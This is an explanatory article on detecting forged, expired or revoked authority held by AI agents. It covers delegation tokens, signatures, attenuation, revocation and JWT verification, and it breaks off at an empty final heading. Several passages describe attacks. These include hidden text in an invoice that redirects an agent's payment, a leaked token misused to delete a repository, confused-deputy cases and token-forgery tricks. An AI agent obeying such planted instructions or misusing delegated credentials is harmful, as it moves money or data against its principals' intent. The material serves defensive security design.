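# Detecting forged, expired or revoked authority in AI agents

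## What an AI agent's authority is and five ways it can be invalid

An AI agent is a program, usually built around a large language model, that carries out a task by choosing its own steps and calling other software. It may read mail, query a database, place an order or pay a bill. A person or organisation delegates the authority to do these things, and every service the agent calls has to decide whether that authority is genuine and still in force. Companies faced this problem with ordinary software long before language models, and most of the methods for checking authority date from then. Agents make the problem harder mainly because they can hand part of a task to other agents, along with some of the authority for it, and the person who delegated the original task may never learn which agents ended up with that authority.

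Suppose Alice, an accounts manager, permits a purchasing agent to pay supplier invoices of up to $5,000 each, from 09:00 to 17:00 on one day. The purchasing agent passes invoices of up to $500 to a payment agent and handles the rest itself. Both agents send their requests to the company's payment service, which moves the money.

Alice is the *principal*, the party whose authority is being used. An organisation or another agent can also be a principal. The *actor* is the agent making the request, which is the purchasing agent for a $3,000 invoice and the payment agent for a $200 one. Alice's stored decision is the *grant*. A *delegation* is the record that carries the granted authority to the purchasing agent, and a second delegation carries a smaller part of it to the payment agent. The rule of *attenuation* says that the second delegation cannot exceed the first, so the purchasing agent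 can pass on a limit of $500 or even $5,000, but not $6,000, and the authority it passes on cannot last beyond 17:00. The *issuer* is the system that creates and signs these records. The payment service is the *verifier*, which checks each request before carrying it out.

Much of the trouble with revocation comes from the difference between the grant and the delegation, which are easy to confuse. The grant sits in a database where Alice can change it. The delegation is a copy of her decision that an agent holds, and it stays the same when she changes her mind.

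Some systems make no such record. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) distinguishes explicit delegation, which produces an artifact such as a token or credential, from implicit delegation, in which the system infers authority from an instruction or the surrounding session. If Alice typed "pay today's invoices" into a chat window while logged in, the payment service could check only her session. The checks described below require an explicit record.

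### What a digital signature proves

A delegation reaches the verifier through the agent, so the verifier needs to check that nobody invented or altered it. The issuer therefore signs it. The issuer has two mathematically linked keys, a private key that it keeps secret and a public key that anyone may have. The signing algorithm uses the private key and the data to produce a short value, the signature. The verifying algorithm takes the public key, the data and the signature and returns true or false. If someone changes $500 to $5,000 in the data, it returns false, and without the private key nobody can feasibly make a new signature that passes.

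A valid signature thus proves only that someone with the private key signed exactly these data. The statement in the data may have been false when it was signed or become false since, and the signer may have had no right to make it. The signature also does not show that the party presenting the record is the one named in it, since anyone can copy a signed file.

To confirm who is calling, the verifier needs another signature, made at the time of the call. *Who is the 'I' in AI?* (Ramil, Al Kafi and colleagues, 2026), a formal model of agent identity, describes the usual method. The verifier chooses a message, the agent signs it with its private key, and the verifier checks the signature against the public key registered for that agent. Passing requires control of the private key, so knowing the agent's identifier is not enough. A thief who has copied the key will still pass.

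### How an authorization server issues a token

In most companies the issuer is an *authorization server* that follows OAuth 2.0, the common internet standard for letting one program use another service on someone's behalf. Usually, Alice signs in to the server and approves what the purchasing agent asks for. The agent then identifies itself to the server, presents evidence of her approval, and receives an access token, a short digital credential that it attaches to each request. An agent that works in the background can start the process itself. *AI Identity* (2026) describes one such flow, in which the agent sends its request directly to the company's identity provider, the provider sends a prompt to the user's registered device, and the agent gets a token once the user approves.

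The token is often a JSON Web Token, a signed list of named fields called claims. These typically include the issuer, the subject (the person or account the token is about), the intended recipient, the permitted scope, and the times when the token becomes valid and expires.

An agent can also trade one token for another. *RFC 8693*, by Jones, Nadalin and colleagues, is the standard for such exchanges. The agent sends the server a token that represents the person it is acting for, and optionally a second token that represents the party who will act. It can also specify the service where it will use the new token and the scope it is requesting. The server validates these, applies its own policy, and either issues a new token or refuses. In the standard's worked example, a front-end service trades the token it received from a caller for one that works at a single back-end service and lasts sixty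 seconds. The payment agent could get its $500 authority in the same way.

The token in that example is a *bearer token*, which works for whoever holds it. Jones and colleagues warn that if the server that exchanges tokens does not make callers identify themselves, anyone with a stolen token can also trade it for others.

### Delegation and impersonation

The new token can allow either impersonation or delegation. Under *impersonation*, it names only Alice. The agent has her rights within the token's limits, and the payment service cannot distinguish the agent from her. Under *delegation*, the agent keeps its own identity, and the token names Alice as the subject and the purchasing agent in a separate claim called "act", for actor. A caller that sends Alice's token with nothing to represent the acting party can get only an impersonation token.

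With impersonation, if Alice's agent pays three hundred invoices in a morning, the payment service's log will show that Alice paid them herself. The service also cannot check whether the right agent is calling, because the token does not identify an agent. Delegation is therefore clearly better for detecting misuse.

The standard allows one "act" claim inside another to record a chain of delegation, so a token for the payment agent can also list the purchasing agent as an earlier actor. According to *AI Identity*, separate claims of this kind let a service verify the full chain of principals. But Jones and colleagues require the service to base its decision on the token's main claims and the current actor alone, and to treat earlier actors as information only. The payment service can therefore see that the purchasing agent was involved but may not refuse the payment for that reason. McGuinness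 (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, notes that the existing specifications also lack a consistent way to represent delegated actors across different kinds of token. That draft proposed one, but the version cited here expired on 1 November 2026.

### Five faults

On Alice's chosen day, the payment service could receive a bad request in any of the following forms.

- *Mismatched actor.* At 10:00 a request arrives with a genuine delegation for the payment agent, but the caller is a travel-booking agent that found the token in a shared log.
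- *Bad signature.* Someone has edited the payment agent's delegation to read $5,000, or has written a new one and signed it with a key that does not belong to the issuer.
- *Expired delegation.* The purchasing agent is working through a backlog and submits an invoice at 17:20. Only the clock is against it.
- *Revoked grant.* At 13:00 Alice notices a duplicate payment and withdraws her permission. Both agents still hold correctly signed tokens that run until 17:00.
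- *Revoked principal.* At 14:00 the company dismisses Alice and disables her account. Nobody touches the grant, but Alice can no longer approve payments, and so no agent should be making them in her name. The same fault arises lower down if the company shuts off the purchasing agent while the payment agent carries on with authority it received from it.

A verifier can detect a bad signature or an expired delegation from the request, the right public keys and a clock. To detect a mismatched actor, it must also test the caller. Revocation doesn't change the request, so the verifier has to learn of it from another source. Token exchange makes this harder because it creates no lasting link between the old and new tokens. Jones and colleagues leave it to each implementation whether revoking the old token affects the new one. Alice's revocation at 13:00 might therefore stop the purchasing agent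 but not the payment agent.

An invoice for $6,000 is different because the delegation is valid but does not cover that amount. An ordinary comparison of the request with the delegation's permitted scope will show this.

### A formal definition of authorization

Ramil and colleagues give an exact condition for when an agent has authority. In slightly simplified notation, user $u$ has authorized agent $a$ to do $p$ at time $t$ when

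$$(u,a)\in \mathrm{Own}\ \land\ \exists\, t_s,t_e:\ \big[(u,a,p,t_s,t_e)\in \mathrm{Del}\ \land\ t_s\le t\le t_e\big]\ \land\ \neg\,\mathrm{Revoked}(u,a,p,t)$$

Here Own is the set of pairs that link each agent to the person responsible for it, and Del is the set of delegations, each with a start time $t_s$ and an end time $t_e$. So a delegation must exist, the time must fall between $t_s$ and $t_e$, and nobody can have revoked the delegation. The user must also own the agent. Many companies would fail this ownership condition, because an IT team is responsible for the purchasing agent and Alice only uses it.

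An expired delegation fails the time condition, and a revoked grant fails the last condition. A mismatched actor fails the existence condition, since Del has no entry for a travel-booking agent. The formula detects this mismatch only if the verifier enters the actual caller. If the verifier copies the agent's name from the token, it will enter "payment agent" and the formula will evaluate to true. A forged delegation is also absent from Del, but the verifier needs a signature check to discover that. Ramil and colleagues define that check separately, and the formula depends on it but doesn't include it.

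A revoked principal violates none of the conditions, because the set of revoked items contains only delegations, not people. At 15:00, an hour after Alice's dismissal, the ownership record is still in place, the delegation exists, the time is within the interval and nobody has revoked the delegation, so the formula still returns true. The company can fix this by revoking all of Alice's delegations whenever it disables her account, or the definition can include another condition, that $u$ is in good standing at time $t$.

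The payment agent does not fit this model well either, because the model's delegator is always a human. To cover the agent, a verifier would have to apply the test to each link in the chain and also check attenuation from one link to the next. The model also assumes a blockchain on which all honest machines agree about what has been revoked, but a payment service with its own copy of the revocation list may be working from a list that is some minutes out of date.

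### OWASP's "Identity and Privilege Abuse"

The best-known catalogue of agent security risks groups them differently. It comes from OWASP, the Open Worldwide Application Security Project, a non-profit whose ranked lists of software weaknesses many security teams use as a checklist. OWASP (2025) published this Top 10 for agentic applications on 9 December 2025, with contributions from more than 100 specialists. Its third entry, ASI03, is "Identity and Privilege Abuse".

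*Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026), a presentation by the list's co-lead, explains the entry as the case where "an agent inherits more authority than it should have". This happens when loose scoping and on-the-fly delegation unintentionally pass on cached credentials, inherited roles and scopes. In its example, a coding assistant holds a powerful token for GitHub, the code-hosting service. During a handoff, the token leaks to a lower-privilege agent that coordinates tasks. An attacker sends that agent a crafted request, and the agent uses the token to make a private repository public or delete it.

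This is a mismatched actor, because the issuer meant the token for the coding assistant and another agent used it. GitHub couldn't detect the mismatch from a bearer token, but it could have refused the request if the token had required *proof of possession*, a demonstration that the caller holds the secret key tied to the token.

PointGuard AI's *OWASP ASI03*, a security vendor's summary of the entry, lists five patterns. The table applies them to Alice's company.

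| Pattern | Example | Would checks for the five faults find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Un-scoped privilege inheritance | The purchasing agent gives the payment agent all its authority instead of the $500 part | Yes, as a mismatched actor, if it hands over its own token. No, if it makes a new delegation for the full $5,000 |
| Memory-based privilege retention | The payment agent keeps a token in memory and uses it in a later session | Yes on the next day, when the token has expired. No on the same afternoon |
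| Cross-agent trust exploitation | The travel-booking agent asks the purchasing agent to pay a bill, and it does | No. The purchasing agent uses its own valid delegation |
| Time-of-check to time-of-use | The service checks a request at 16:55 and pays at 17:10 | Yes, if it checks again at the moment of payment |
| Synthetic identity injection | An attacker registers an agent called "Finance Admin Helper" | Yes, if the helper calls the payment service itself. No, if it talks the purchasing agent into calling |

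The vendor's list and the five faults overlap only partly, and each includes items the other lacks. The vendor's list barely covers forged signatures, and it includes a principal's dismissal only as one of the things that might change between check and use. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) states that in long chains, a check at the start is not enough to catch such changes, and a revocation in the middle of a task must interrupt the agents. Other readings of ASI03 are closer to the five faults. *Towards Security-Auditable LLM Agents* (2026) counts forged identities under ASI03 and has auditors trace a suspect claim of privilege back to forged context, poisoned memory or an invalid delegation.

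### The confused deputy

In most of the "no" entries in the table, an agent uses valid authority for someone who should not benefit from it. Security engineers call such an agent a *confused deputy*. The term is older than AI agents, and *Proof-of-Continuity* (2026) retells the classic case. A compiler had permission to write usage statistics into a protected system directory, which also held the billing file. A user ran the compiler and gave the billing file's name as the place for debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the file. The compiler had the right to write to that file although the user did not, so the overwrite happened without anyone forging or stealing authority.

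The paper turns this into a definition with four conditions: the user lacks a privilege, the deputy has it, the user sends the deputy a request, and the deputy exercises the privilege as a result. This definition is too broad because it also covers the compiler recording its statistics. Each time, the user's request caused the compiler to write to a file that the user had no permission to change, but its installers wanted it to do that. The two writes differ in whether the owner of the authority meant it to be used that way, and the four conditions don't include the owner's intent.

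*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) gives a modern version. An employee asks an agent to show all salaries. The employee has no access to the personnel database, but the agent has access for its administrative work, so it provides the salaries. Delegation tokens do help here, because a database that receives both the employee's and the agent's names can apply the employee's permissions instead of the agent's.

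These checks help much less when the instruction comes from a third party. *Delegation Without Trust* (2026) describes an attacker who plants text in material the agent reads, so that the agent uses its legitimate authority for the attacker's goal: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." The paper rightly lists token theft as a separate threat, because a thief has to obtain a credential and this attacker does not. Suppose a supplier's invoice contains a line of hidden text with new bank details, and at 11:00 the purchasing agent pays $4,900 into the wrong account. The caller is the agent named in the delegation, the signature is valid, the payment falls within the permitted time, and Alice and her grant are both in good standing.

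Requests between agents create the same vulnerability. In a training lesson from the security company Snyk, an operations agent accepts a forwarded message without checking it because it came from another agent. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* argues that language models are especially prone to this because their training generally does not teach them to question the authority of whoever sends a prompt.

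A tighter grant limits the damage even when no check detects the misuse. Alice's grant caps the amount of each invoice but not the daily total, so forty false invoices at $4,900 each would all pass, for a total of $196,000.

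## Recording a delegation so that others can check it

The payment service can compare a request only with what the delegation contains, so each field that the issuer leaves out hides some fault. Alice's delegation to the purchasing agent might look like this:

```
identifier:   D-1
principal:    Alice, accounts manager
actor:        purchasing agent
actor's key:  the purchasing agent's public key
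permits:      pay supplier invoices, at most 5,000 USD each
recipient:    payment service
valid:        4 December 2026, 09:00 to 17:00
parent:       none
signature:    by the authorization server, over all the lines above
```

The second delegation, D-2, has the same layout. It names the payment agent and its key, lowers the limit to 500 USD and gives D-1 as its parent.

| Missing field | What the payment service can no longer detect |
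|---|---|
| Principal | A revoked principal, because the service does not know whose account to look up |
| Actor | A mismatched actor |
| Actor's key | A mismatched actor that gives the right name, unless the service can find the key in a registry |
| Permitted actions and limits | An invoice that is too large, or a second delegation wider than the first |
| Recipient | A delegation that the issuer meant for some other service |
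| Start and end times | An expired delegation, or one that an agent uses too early |
| Identifier | A revoked grant, because the service has nothing to look up |
| Parent | Any fault further up, such as the company shutting off the purchasing agent |
| Signature | A forgery, which could have any values in the other fields |

Even a complete record can fail if the software misreads one of its fields. *A Gateway Architecture for Enterprise MCP Authentication* (2026) describes a gateway between a company's agents and its tools. The agent gets a token addressed to itself, then exchanges it for one addressed to the gateway. During the exchange, the server has to check that the first token names the agent as recipient. The most common misconfiguration is to look for the gateway's name instead, which rejects legitimate requests because the first token doesn't contain that name.

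The principal field names Alice but doesn't show that she was at the keyboard. *Binding Biometrics with AI Agent Identifiers for Delegation of Authority* (2026) proposes combining a fresh biometric reading from the user with the agent's identifier and scope, so that software can recover the identifier and scope only after a biometric match. This would be better evidence of who delegated, but someone would have to store biometric data, which Alice can't change if it leaks.

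### Linked tokens for the user, the agent and the delegation

South, Marro and colleagues (2025) made an early proposal for such a record in *Authenticated Delegation and Authorized AI Agents*, which appeared in January 2025. It builds on OpenID Connect, the extension of OAuth 2.0 that many websites use for login, and it needs three tokens:

- The *user ID token* is the one that a login provider already issues when Alice signs in.
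- The *agent ID token* identifies the agent, which Alice has registered with the provider. It can also describe what the agent can and cannot do.
- The *delegation token* states the agent's permitted scope and its validity conditions, such as an expiry time or an address for checking revocation. It also contains references to the other two tokens, for example their hashes. A hash is a short fingerprint of some data that changes whenever the data change.

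The hashes stop anyone from combining Alice's delegation with a different agent's ID token. South and colleagues use an invented case to show why it helps to describe the agent's limits. A doctor's agent logs in to a patient portal with the doctor's ordinary credentials, and the portal gives it every record, including a video that it can't process. The agent makes a diagnosis from the text alone, and the doctor overlooks its standard caveat.

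Alice signs the delegation token herself, whereas the authorization server signs D-1. The server's signature is more convenient because the payment service needs only one public key to check everybody's delegations. But anyone who controls the server can forge a delegation from Alice. Her own signature prevents that, provided she keeps her private key safe and the payment service knows which public key is hers.

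In April 2026, *AI Identity* still found no widely deployed token format with an explicit delegation chain that a verifier could check cryptographically.

### Attenuation as a subset rule

The scope of a delegation can be treated as the set of requests that it permits. Attenuation then means

$$\mathrm{scope}(\text{child})\subseteq\mathrm{scope}(\text{parent})$$

Every invoice of up to $500 is also an invoice of up to $5,000, so D-2 passes. A verifier only has to compare each delegation with its parent, because if none grants more than its parent, the last one can't grant more than Alice's.

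The comparison is easy for amounts, times and lists of accounts, but much harder for ordinary language, since nobody can compute whether "routine supplier costs" is a subset of "office expenses". South and colleagues conclude that natural-language limits are too unreliable to enforce on their own. They suggest that a language model translate the user's words into structured rules, which the user then reviews, and they leave testing these translations to later work.

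*Authority Documents and Scoped Authority for Agent-Action Evidence* (Schrock, 2026) proposes a signed record in which, for example, a chief financial officer may release payments of up to $50,000. The verifier must refuse a request that omits the amount or the currency, and a limit in dollars cannot authorize a payment in another currency. Under this rule, Alice's agent could not pay a €400 invoice. The proposal is an Internet-Draft, a working document that an individual can submit to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which publishes internet standards. It is not itself a standard, and it lapses on 5 February 2027 unless someone renews it.

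The subset rule also doesn't limit totals. Suppose Alice adds a daily limit of $20,000 to D-1. The purchasing agent could make two delegations with a daily limit of $20,000 each, and both would pass, although together they permit $40,000. To enforce the original limit, the payment service has to keep a running total of spending across every delegation descended from D-1.

The count must also stay correct when requests arrive simultaneously. *Provable Authority* (Blackburn, Hines and colleagues, 2026), a white paper from the vendor ChainIT, points out that two requests can read the same remaining balance and both go through. The paper's Authority Protocol therefore reserves the money in one indivisible step before it authorizes the payment. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026), a survey of the field, describes a research system called Bounded Agents that also tracks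 budgets. Its guarantee assumes that the system decides on requests one at a time.

### Five formats for the record

**A shared API key** is a long secret string that a service gives to a customer's software. If the company puts one key into both agents, a call to the payment service shows only that the caller has the company's key. It doesn't show which agent made the call or that Alice is involved, and the key itself carries no limits. Keys remain popular because they require few resources and no other server. The service looks up the key at each call, so deleting it takes effect at once. Deletion also stops every other program that uses the key, which gives administrators a reason to put off deleting it.

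**An OAuth token** can hold most of the fields in D-1, and South and colleagues note that mature software already exists for renewing such tokens, revoking them and restricting them to one recipient. The main drawback is that delegation depends on the authorization server. The purchasing agent has to contact the server for each narrower token, and if the server is down, nobody can delegate. The server also signs the final token, including the list of earlier actors, so the payment service has to trust the server that the purchasing agent passed its authority on. *OAuth Actor Receipts for Delegation Provenance* (McGuinness, 2026) proposes adding a signed receipt for each step that records which issuer added each actor. *OAuth Delegation Chain* (2026) aims to limit what each later agent may do. Both are Internet-Drafts submitted by individuals, and the April version of McGuinness's draft expired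 on 29 October.

**A capability token** carries a specific permission, and in some designs its holder can narrow it without asking a server. The best-known design is the macaroon, which Birgisson and colleagues introduced in 2014. It uses HMAC, a function that turns a secret and a message into a short value from which nobody can feasibly recover the secret. The issuer and the verifier share a secret *K*, and *c* is a new restriction, here "at most 500 USD":

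$$s_0=\mathrm{HMAC}(K,\text{D-1}),\qquad s_1=\mathrm{HMAC}(s_0,c)$$

The purchasing agent holds *s*₀. It computes *s*₁ itself and gives the payment agent *s*₁ along with the text of D-1 and the restriction. The payment agent can add more restrictions in the same way, but it can't remove *c*, because that would require *s*₀. The payment service starts from *K*, repeats the calculation and compares the results.

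This makes delegation fast and independent of any server, but every verifier needs *K*, and anyone with *K* can create new tokens. The calculation also leaves no evidence of who added a restriction. A thief can use the token unless a restriction names the caller's key. Zhou and Zhang describe CAPMAS, an agent system that combines macaroons with a method of choosing the initial scope by its meaning. Attenuation stops that scope from growing later but doesn't correct an initial scope that was too wide.

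A **verifiable credential** is a signed set of claims that its holder keeps and can show to any service, without involving a central provider each time. The holder can often reveal only some of the claims, which helps privacy. South and colleagues warn that if companies used these credentials, they would have to rebuild much of what OpenID Connect already does well, such as renewal and revocation.

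*Interoperable Architecture for Digital Identity Delegation for AI Agents with Blockchain Integration* (Saavedra Martinez, 2026) adapts the idea into a separate record called a delegation grant. Its required fields include the issuer, the subject, the scope and the key that the acting agent must prove it controls. The verifier checks each grant's format, signature, times and revocation status. It then checks that each grant's scope lies within the previous grant's, that the caller controls the right key, and that the chain leads back to a trusted root without looping. These checks catch a caller with the wrong key as well as a forged or widened delegation. A prototype rejected altered signatures, widened scopes and broken chains.

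Saavedra Martinez also timed 1,200 valid requests. Verification took about 7 milliseconds on average with no delegation and 51 with three delegations. Requiring a fingerprint of the chain on a blockchain added about 24 milliseconds to the whole request, but the "blockchain" was a file on the same computer, so the result is weak evidence of the delay on a real one. All the timings are doubtful, because chains of two, chains of three and blockchain-anchored chains have the same median (44.18 milliseconds) and 95th percentile (242.78 milliseconds). Separate measurements would be very unlikely to match this exactly. Saavedra Martinez originally planned to build the whole architecture around a blockchain but later made it optional.

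**A signed receipt in an append-only log** adds public evidence of when the user delegated authority. Nelson (2026), in *Delegation Receipt Protocol for AI Agent Authorization*, proposes that the user sign the receipt and submit it to a log in which each entry contains the hash of the previous one. The agent must wait for the log to confirm the entry before starting. This too is an individual's Internet-Draft, and the current version expires on 15 December 2026.

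The receipt can expose some changes that the other formats miss. It contains a hash of the instructions that the agent's operator showed to Alice, so the hash no longer matches if the operator later rewrites them. An optional field holds a hash of Alice's roles and entitlements, which lets the verifier detect changes to them. By default, the verifier still permits the action after such a change and only asks for a new authorization, which would be a poor default for a company that has just dismissed her.

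Nelson acknowledges that linking the entries does not stop a dishonest log operator from dropping the latest entries or showing different versions to different people, and recommends independent monitoring. The draft's list of receipt fields includes the user's public key but no key for the agent and no intended recipient, so those fields alone cannot show that a travel-booking agent is using a copied receipt. The draft also has the agent perform the checks. A compromised agent could skip them, so the payment service would have to repeat them.

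The last four formats can include an end time, but all five need a separate check for revocation. The table shows where they differ.

| Format | Wrong caller | Altered limits | Second delegation wider than the first | Dependence on other systems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shared API key | No | No, the key has no limits in it | No, the whole key passes on | None |
| OAuth token | Yes, if tied to a key | Yes | The server should refuse to issue it | Authorization server for each new delegation |
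| Macaroon | Only if a restriction names the caller's key | Yes | Nobody can make one without *K* | None for narrowing, but each verifier needs *K* |
| Delegation grant | Yes | Yes | Yes | A source of revocation status |
| Logged receipt | Not from the listed fields | Yes | Yes | Log and timestamp service before work starts |

An OAuth token tied to a key is probably enough for two agents inside one company, since the company already runs and trusts the server that issues the token. Signed grants are more useful when the agents belong to different companies that don't want to depend on each other's servers.

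### Checking a chain from the last agent to the root

Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao (2026), in *AGENTCAP*, built a system in which a policy engine issues a short-lived signed token for each action that an agent proposes. A gateway checks the token just before the action happens. An agent may delegate its token to another agent in the same session if

$$a'=a,\quad r'=r,\quad b'\le b,\quad e'\le e,\quad d'<d$$

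The marks denote the child's values. The action *a* and the resource *r* must stay the same, which is stricter than the subset rule. The number of permitted calls *b* may not increase, the expiry time *e* may not be later, and the number of further delegations *d* must decrease, so every chain eventually ends.

The budget *b* counts calls, not money, so Alice's company would need to add a spending limit that, like *b*, may not increase. It would also use shorter expiry times than hers. In AGENTCAP's banking example, a payment token lasts thirty seconds and works once, so each invoice would need a new chain.

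With those changes, suppose the payment agent asks to pay a $200 invoice and presents D-2 and D-1. The policy engine has signed D-1, and the purchasing agent has signed D-2. The gateway proceeds as follows:

1. It checks the purchasing agent's signature on D-2.
2. It compares D-2 with the limits of D-1 and finds that $500 is within $5,000.
3. It checks that nobody has revoked D-2.
4. It checks that nobody has revoked D-1 and that the policy engine's signature on it is valid.
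5. It compares the request with D-2, including the caller, the time, the remaining calls and the amount.

The $200 payment goes through. An invoice for $600 fails at step 5, even though the purchasing agent could have paid it under D-1.

A forged limit of $8,000 fails at a different step depending on how it was forged. If the payment agent edits D-2, the purchasing agent's signature no longer matches and step 1 fails. If an attacker controls the purchasing agent and has it sign a new D-2 for $8,000, the signature is genuine, and a verifier that checked only signatures would accept it. Step 2 still fails because $8,000 exceeds the $5,000 limit in D-1. If the attacker also raises the limit in D-1, the policy engine's signature no longer matches and step 4 fails.

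Step 2 depends on where the parent's limits come from. AGENTCAP takes them from a snapshot made at delegation. If the purchasing agent could write that snapshot itself, it could enter $10,000 and pass, so the gateway should check that the snapshot matches the signed D-1.

AGENTCAP's token also has no field for a human principal. Alice's dismissal would not affect the gateway's decisions unless someone revoked D-1 or changed the policy.

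Direct evidence on delegation is limited. AGENTCAP rejected all nine attempts to widen delegated authority or reuse it in another session, but Kabbinamakki Suresh and Gao designed those attempts themselves, and they leave delegation between separately managed agents to future work. AGENTCAP took a median of 0.15 milliseconds to check a chain of three, less than one three-hundredth of Saavedra Martinez's average. Both prototypes check only a handful of signatures, so most of the difference probably comes from the surrounding software. The cryptography takes so little time that a service has little reason to skip it.

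AGENTCAP's evaluation mostly covers hidden instructions, like the false bank details in the supplier's invoice. AGENTCAP can require that a sensitive value, such as a payee, also appear in a source that the company trusts. On AgentDojo, a benchmark with 949 attacked tasks, AGENTCAP's checks, including this one, cut the attackers' success rate from 45.6% to 5.1% with GPT-4o and from 33.2% to zero with GPT-5.4. The share of ordinary tasks that the agents completed also fell, by 3.1 percentage points with GPT-4o and 7.2 with GPT-5.4. These attacks were not adapted to AGENTCAP, so a determined attacker might do better. Alice's company would also need a reliable list of suppliers' bank details, or the gateway would block legitimate invoices.

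### Permission for a single payment

D-1 lets the purchasing agent pay any number of invoices from any sender. A *payment mandate* instead ties the permission to one transaction. The *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, or AP2, which came from Google, uses hashes to do this.

Suppose the purchasing agent orders printer toner for $480. The shop sends it a signed checkout that lists the goods and the price. The agent then needs two signed mandates, one to show the shop that the agent may buy these goods and one to show the payment side that the agent may pay for them. Both contain the hash of the signed checkout. If someone changes the price to $4,800 or attaches the payment mandate to a different order, the hashes no longer match.

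In AP2's direct mode, Alice sees the final checkout and approves both mandates. In autonomous mode, she approves "open" mandates in advance. These contain her constraints and the agent's public key. When the agent finds the toner, it signs "closed" mandates for that one checkout. The verifiers check that the agent's key is the one in the open mandates and that the purchase meets the constraints. Alice gives her approval on a screen controlled by ordinary code, with no language model, because AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker.

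AP2 still relies on the agent not to make several purchases under one open mandate. It forbids the agent to present the mandate again unless the first attempt was rejected, but a compromised agent could ignore this, so verifiers should keep their own record of the mandates they have accepted. Hidden text could also steer the agent to a dishonest shop, and the mandates would still be valid if Alice's constraints allowed that shop. AP2 does not yet cover delegation from one shopping agent to another, so the purchasing agent couldn't use it to give the payment agent its $500 authority.

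The Authority Protocol by Blackburn and colleagues goes further by using a single-use credential to authorize one exact transaction, with a hash that covers the payer, payee, amount and other details. The agent can act alone within its limits, but a new payee or a changed destination requires biometric approval from a person with separate authority. That rule would have held the payment to the false bank account at least until the approver looked at it.

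The payment industry has not yet settled on a standard. In April, the FIDO Alliance (2026), an industry group for login standards, announced that it would develop specifications for payments by agents, starting from AP2 and Mastercard's Verifiable Intent. EMVCo, the card networks' joint technical body, is working on a way to show the parties to a card payment what the consumer authorized an agent to do. According to PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026), merchants, card issuers and networks do not routinely exchange that information.

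## Checking the signature and who issued it

Suppose the authorization server issues D-1 as a JSON Web Token. The token is a single line of text in three parts, with a period between each. The header gives the signing algorithm and an identifier for the key, the payload holds the fields of the delegation, and the last part is the signature over the other two. When the purchasing agent sends this token with an invoice, the payment service needs to know that the company's authorization server signed exactly this text. It should check in this order:

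1. Parse the token and reject anything that departs from the exact format.
2. Check that the algorithm in the header is one that the service already allows for this issuer.
3. Take the public key from a source that the service's operators chose in advance, never from the token itself.
4. Verify the signature over the exact bytes that arrived.
5. Confirm that the key belongs to the issuer in the token, and that the token comes from the right organisation's account with that issuer.
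6. Only then read the limit, the times and the other claims.

*JSON Web Token Best Current Practices* (Sheffer, Hardt and Jones, 2026) gives the IETF's current guidance on these checks. It attributes the published attacks to vague specifications, incomplete software and applications that use the tokens incorrectly. The document is a working-group draft dated 21 August 2026 and will replace the 2020 version if the IETF approves it.

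The service has to read the header and the issuer's name before it has verified anything, because it needs them to choose which key to try. It can safely use these unverified values to select from its own list of issuers, algorithms and keys, but it must never let them add to that list.

### What goes wrong without each step

A well-formed token contains only letters, digits, dashes, underscores and periods. Some libraries also accept signed data in another layout, which has braces and quotation marks. If the payment service verifies a message in that layout but then finds the claims by splitting the text at the periods, an attacker can make it verify one payload and read another. Strict parsing prevents this by rejecting any text that contains a brace.

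The algorithm matters because whoever writes the token also writes the header that names it. The standard includes an algorithm called "none" for tokens that some other mechanism protects. Some libraries accepted tokens with "none" in the header without checking a signature. Other developers blocked "none" only in lowercase, but their software ignored capitalization when it read the algorithm's name, so "noNE" got past the block and still turned off the signature check.

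A subtler failure involves two real algorithms, RS256 and HS256. RS256 signs with a private key and verifies with a public one. HS256, the HMAC method that macaroons use, does both with a shared secret. Some libraries let the header decide which to use. An attacker could write "HS256" there and compute an HMAC with the issuer's public key as the secret. The library would repeat the calculation with the same key, get the same value and accept the token. Sheffer and colleagues therefore require a fixed list of allowed algorithms and exactly one algorithm for each key. *Error Codes*, the documentation of a delegation system for agents, describes a strict verifier that rejects any header that doesn't specify EdDSA, the system's only signature algorithm.

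Taking the key from the message defeats the check, since a forger can sign with a new key and enclose the matching public key. Authlib, a Python library for building OAuth servers, had this flaw until version 1.6.9. According to *CVE-2026-27962 Detail*, an entry in the US government's National Vulnerability Database, the library used the key in the token's header whenever the calling program had not supplied one. A header can also contain a web address for the key, and a service that follows it without checking it might fetch the attacker's key or send requests to machines inside the company's network. An attacker can even use a plain key identifier to attack the database where the service looks it up.

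The service must check the signature against the exact bytes it received, then read the claims from those same bytes. The same data can be written in JSON with different spacing or field order, so a service that parses the payload and writes it out again before checking the signature will reject genuine tokens.

Successfully decrypting a token doesn't prove who wrote it, because anyone with the payment service's public key can encrypt a token for that service, and anyone may have that key. NVD's *CVE-2026-29000 Detail* describes a related flaw in pac4j-jwt, a login library. An attacker could put an unsigned token naming any user and role inside an encrypted one, and the library would skip the signature check. Sheffer and colleagues require software that accepts nested tokens to validate both layers and reject the entire token if either fails.

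After verifying the signature, the payment service still needs to check the token's type and intended recipient. One authorization server may sign login tokens, delegations and logout notices, and if two kinds have similar fields, the service could mistake a login token for a delegation. A specific type in the header prevents this, but the common value "JWT" is too general to help. *Protecting Tokens and Assertions from Forgery, Theft, and Misuse* (Galluzzo and Regenscheid, 2025) recommends an immediate security alert when the named recipient is wrong or missing. The report is a draft from the US standards institute NIST, written with the cybersecurity agency CISA for federal agencies and their cloud providers.

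### The issuer and the tenant

Suppose the payment service also accepts tokens from a travel supplier's authorization server, and keeps the public keys of both servers in one pool. The supplier could sign a token that names Alice's company as the issuer. The service would find a key in the pool that verifies the signature and accept the token. To prevent this, the service has to check the signature using only keys that belong to the issuer named in the token.

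Even that may not be enough when a company rents its authorization server. A provider serves many organisations, each with its own set of accounts, or *tenant*, and may sign all their tokens with the same key. A valid signature then shows only that the provider issued the token for one of its customers. A stranger could open a tenant with the same provider, create a user called Alice, and get a genuine token in that name. The payment service therefore has to check that the token comes from its own company's tenant. Microsoft's *Secure applications and APIs by validating claims* suggests using the tenant's and user's identifiers together when deciding on access, so that the service doesn't confuse the two Alices.

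To prevent this mix-up, Galluzzo and Regenscheid want providers to limit each signing key to the smallest reasonable group, such as a single tenant, and to make it useless outside that group. The stranger's token would then fail the signature check. Dropping the tenant check would still be unwise, because the payment service can't verify how carefully the provider manages its keys.

### A changed limit

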